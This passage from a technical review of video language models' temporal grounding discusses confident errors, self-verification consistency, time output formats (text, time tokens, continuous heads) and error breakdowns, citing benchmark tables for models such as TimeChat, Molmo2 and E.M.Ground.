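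Recovering the interval from the attention signal raised mIoU on the three corrected test sets by at most 3.5 points for MiMo-VL, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. The gain should have been far larger if these newer models usually located the right interval but failed to write it down. Because the attention signal is imperfect, the gain is only a lower limit on the accuracy lost in the writing step. Still, the small gain and the narrow lead over Qwen2.5-VL's own pipeline suggest that the answer format is a major problem for models that haven't been trained to write times and a much smaller one for models that have.

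### Confident errors

A model can be confident in a wrong time, so its uncertainty may not reveal the error. Huang and colleagues assessed confidence using entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Low entropy means that the model strongly favoured what it wrote. In three older grounding models, TimeChat, LITA and VTG-LLM, 77 to 80% of the wrong answers had low entropy.

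They also report that using high entropy to detect errors gave an F1 below 0.36, less than the 0.50 they expect from random guessing. This largely restates the finding that 77 to 80% of errors have low entropy. A detector that flags high entropy would catch at most 23% of the errors, so even if all its flags were correct, its F1 could not exceed 2 × 0.23 / 1.23, or 0.37.

The AUROC is more informative because it doesn't depend on a threshold between high and low entropy. It was between 0.54 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so for these three models a time reported with low entropy is only slightly more likely to be right than one reported with high entropy.

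All three models were trained to answer with times, and none is among the four in the scanning comparison. Training on a fixed answer pattern may itself produce this confidence, much as TimeChat gave a time for every false query in Lee and colleagues' test. It is unknown whether GPT, Gemini or Qwen2.5-VL is equally confident when wrong.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

If a model's written times are unreliable but its yes-or-no judgement is good, it should be able to catch its own mistakes. In the consistency study, Jung and colleagues tested an easier task: whether a model can confirm its own correct answers. They took 707 queries from Charades-STA and 1,422 from ActivityNet Captions, kept only the answers with an IoU of at least 0.5, and asked the model whether the event happens between the two times it had just given.

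A model can't do well on this test by always answering "yes", because some questions ask whether the event is missing from that interval, and others change the event, for example from raking leaves to raking grass. Random answers would be right half the time.

The study also tested whether models follow an event that moves. The researchers shifted the event's frames to another place in the video and repeated the query. The table gives results for Charades-STA. The last two columns cover only the queries that the model had located correctly.

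| Model | R1@0.5 | Confirmed its own answer | Found the event after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA | 14.2% | 53.3% | 37.6% |
| VTimeLLM | 27.3% | 43.7% | 26.9% |
| TimeChat | 30.5% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 62.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6% | 65.8% | 71.7% |

Four open models were close to chance at confirming correct answers, with AUROC scores of 49% to 53% in *Can Video Large Language Models Comprehend Language in Videos?*, an earlier workshop paper by the same team (Jung, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). VTG-LLM did far worse than chance, at 23.1%, partly because it often answered yes-or-no questions with a time. The commercial models did better, but even Gemini failed to confirm a third of its own correct answers.

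Most open models also gave nearly the same answer after the event had moved. For VideoChat2 and Video-LLaVA, the answers before and after the move had an average IoU of about 0.8, although the event's old and new positions overlapped by only 20% on average. These models were probably guessing a plausible position from the query, so some of their correct answers were lucky, and there is little reason to expect the models to confirm those answers. Gemini's answers moved with the event far more often.

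The success of clip scanning, which relies on yes-or-no questions, does not contradict these results, because the two tests require different abilities. In clip scanning, the model receives only the clip in question and needs no numbers. In the consistency study, it receives the whole video and has to work out which frames lie between, say, 12 and 20 seconds. Direct prediction requires the same link between numbers and frames, in the opposite direction. Both results therefore fit a model that can recognise an event in a clip it is given but is poor at matching times to frames.

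The consistency study is also stricter about content. In clip scanning, a model only has to score the right moment above other moments for one query. A model that responds to a garden and a person with a rake could do that and still accept "raking grass". The studies also test different models, with some overlap only in Huang and colleagues' entropy test. Neither team made a direct comparison, which would ask the same model the same question twice, once with the interval given in words and once with the video cut to that interval.

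Training can teach a model to report more accurate times without improving its ability to check them. After ordinary training on Charades-STA, TimeChat's R1@0.5 on the test queries rose from 30.5% to 55.8%, but the share of correct answers it confirmed fell from 45.9% to 30.0%. When Jung and colleagues added training examples that asked the model to check and correct descriptions and times, R1@0.5 reached 76.2% and the model confirmed 58.8% of its correct answers. This is some evidence that practice in linking times to content and content to times improves grounding.

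### Numbers, time tokens and continuous outputs

Developers can also change what the model produces. The simplest option is to have it write times as ordinary text, such as "from 52.0 to 63.0 seconds". Another is to add tokens to the model's vocabulary that stand only for times. Wu and colleagues' LITA does this by splitting every video into the same number of equal chunks, each with its own token. With 100 chunks, each would cover 0.3 seconds of a 30-second clip but 36 seconds of an hour-long video, which is too coarse to locate a brief event precisely.

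A third option leaves the vocabulary out of it. The model produces a placeholder, and a small added network converts the model's internal state at that point into a time. In the version that Jin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?*, tested, the network assigns probabilities *p*₀ to *p*₃₂ to 33 points spaced evenly over the video. The time is their weighted average:

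time = *T* × Σ *p*ᵢ × (*i*/32),

where *T* is the video's length. In a 32-second video, equal weight on points 10 and 11 gives 10.5 seconds, so the answer can fall between points. Averaging has a drawback when the model is torn between two moments. Equal weight on points 5 and 25 gives 15 seconds, when neither event is happening.

Jin and colleagues trained five small open models, once for each format, on the same 1.2 million examples with 32 frames per video. The table gives mIoU for three of them, in percent.

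| Model | Test set | Text | Time tokens | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-0.5B | Charades-STA | 16.2 | 21.9 | 43.4 |
| Molmo2-4B | Charades-STA | 23.9 | 32.3 | 56.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | Charades-STA | 27.5 | 35.1 | 57.1 |
| SmolVLM2-0.5B | QVHighlights | 12.9 | 18.6 | 50.4 |
| Molmo2-4B | QVHighlights | 19.0 | 27.5 | 59.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | QVHighlights | 21.8 | 31.5 | 61.2 |

The continuous format outperformed the others by a wide margin for every model, and the smallest model using it did better than the largest model writing times as text. It was also faster than time tokens because the added network produces the start and end times at once. On a 2.2-billion-parameter model, it took 0.79 seconds per query, compared with 1.38 for time tokens.

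The text scores are suspiciously low, though. After more than a million training examples, Molmo2-8B scored 27.5% on Charades-STA, about what it would get by always answering with the whole video. TimeLens-7B also writes its times as text and scored 42.3% on the same queries, so text output can score well above Molmo2-8B's result.

The continuous format probably did better because its network only predicts a fraction of the video, which software multiplies by the real length. The text version must write absolute seconds, but the prompts that Jin and colleagues print don't state how long the video is. Huang and colleagues found that leaving out the length lowered Qwen2.5-VL's R1@0.5 by almost 10 points. The text version is based on VTimeLLM, which originally wrote relative positions from 00 to 99. Jin and colleagues changed these to seconds to keep the comparison fair, but the change may have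 made it less fair. Time tokens also stand for absolute seconds and did better than text, so the format probably matters in its own right. The size of the gap is uncertain.

Continuous outputs require adding a component to the model and training it, which is possible with open models but not with GPT or Gemini used through an interface. Clip scanning needs no training but does need access to the model's probabilities.

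### Which errors a change of format removes

Jin and colleagues also sorted the failures of three published systems on Charades-STA, counting any answer with an IoU below 0.5 as a failure. A search error, which they call a temporal hallucination, is an answer that doesn't overlap the correct interval at all. In a boundary error, the system finds the event but gives an interval that is too long or too short. In a meaning error, the system misreads the query, for example by confusing opening with closing. The last three columns estimate how common each error is among all queries by combining its share of the failures with each system's published R1@0.5.

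| System | Search, share of failures | Boundary, share of failures | Meaning, share of failures | Search, all queries | Boundary, all queries | Meaning, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTimeLLM (text) | 61.4% | 34.6% | 4.0% | 45% | 25% | 3% |
| TRACE (time tokens) | 54.1% | 42.4% | 3.5% | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| DisTime (continuous) | 29.3% | 66.5% | 4.2% | 12% | 26% | 2% |

DisTime and VTimeLLM both make boundary errors on about one in four queries, but these errors make up twice as large a share of DisTime's failures. DisTime does better because it makes far fewer search errors, which is surprising because one might expect a continuous output to help mainly with precision.

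The format may not be the cause, since the three systems also use different base models and training data, and DisTime's base model is the newest. A model that recognises more events would make fewer search errors whatever format it used.

The reported share of meaning errors is probably too low. A model that confuses opening a cabinet with closing it will usually point to the wrong part of the video, so its answer looks like a search error. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, TRACE and VTimeLLM both entirely missed a person opening a cabinet. The researchers labelled these as meaning errors, although they fit the definition of a search error equally well. The labels are also imprecise, as one answer labelled disjoint overlaps the event by almost a second.

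A more controlled comparison comes from *Temporal Grounding of Video Large Language Model via Holistic Event Perception*, whose team built a model called E.M.Ground to improve on E.T.Chat. Both avoid writing numbers by matching special tokens against the frames. E.T.Chat uses one token to find the start frame and another to find the end frame, while E.M.Ground uses a single token to find every frame that belongs to the event. On 1,000 queries, the counts were as follows:

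| Error | E.T.Chat | E.M.Ground |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap with the event | 242 | 126 |
| One segment entirely inside the other | 247 | 134 |

E.M.Ground fixed 130 of E.T.Chat's 242 complete misses and introduced 14 new ones. The second row is harder to interpret because the paper's text and chart caption contradict each other. The text describes predictions that lie inside the event and so are too short, but the caption describes events that lie inside the predictions, which would make the predictions too long. E.M.Ground improves on E.T.Chat either way, but we can't tell from the counts whether E.T.Chat's predictions tend to be too short or too long.

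Matching the whole event accounts for about half of the gain. Replacing the two tokens with a single token raised F1 from 38.6% to 45.1% with the architecture, data and training unchanged, and the full model reached 52.0%. The single token also made the model less dependent on how the last frame looks. In the test with a displaced last frame, E.T.Chat followed that frame in 62.4% of cases and E.M.Ground in 11.8%.

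However, E.M.Ground scored 30.9% and E.T.Chat 30.8% on a task that requires finding every occurrence of an action in a long video. The new output made segments more complete for the events the model found, but it didn't help the model find the ones it had missed.
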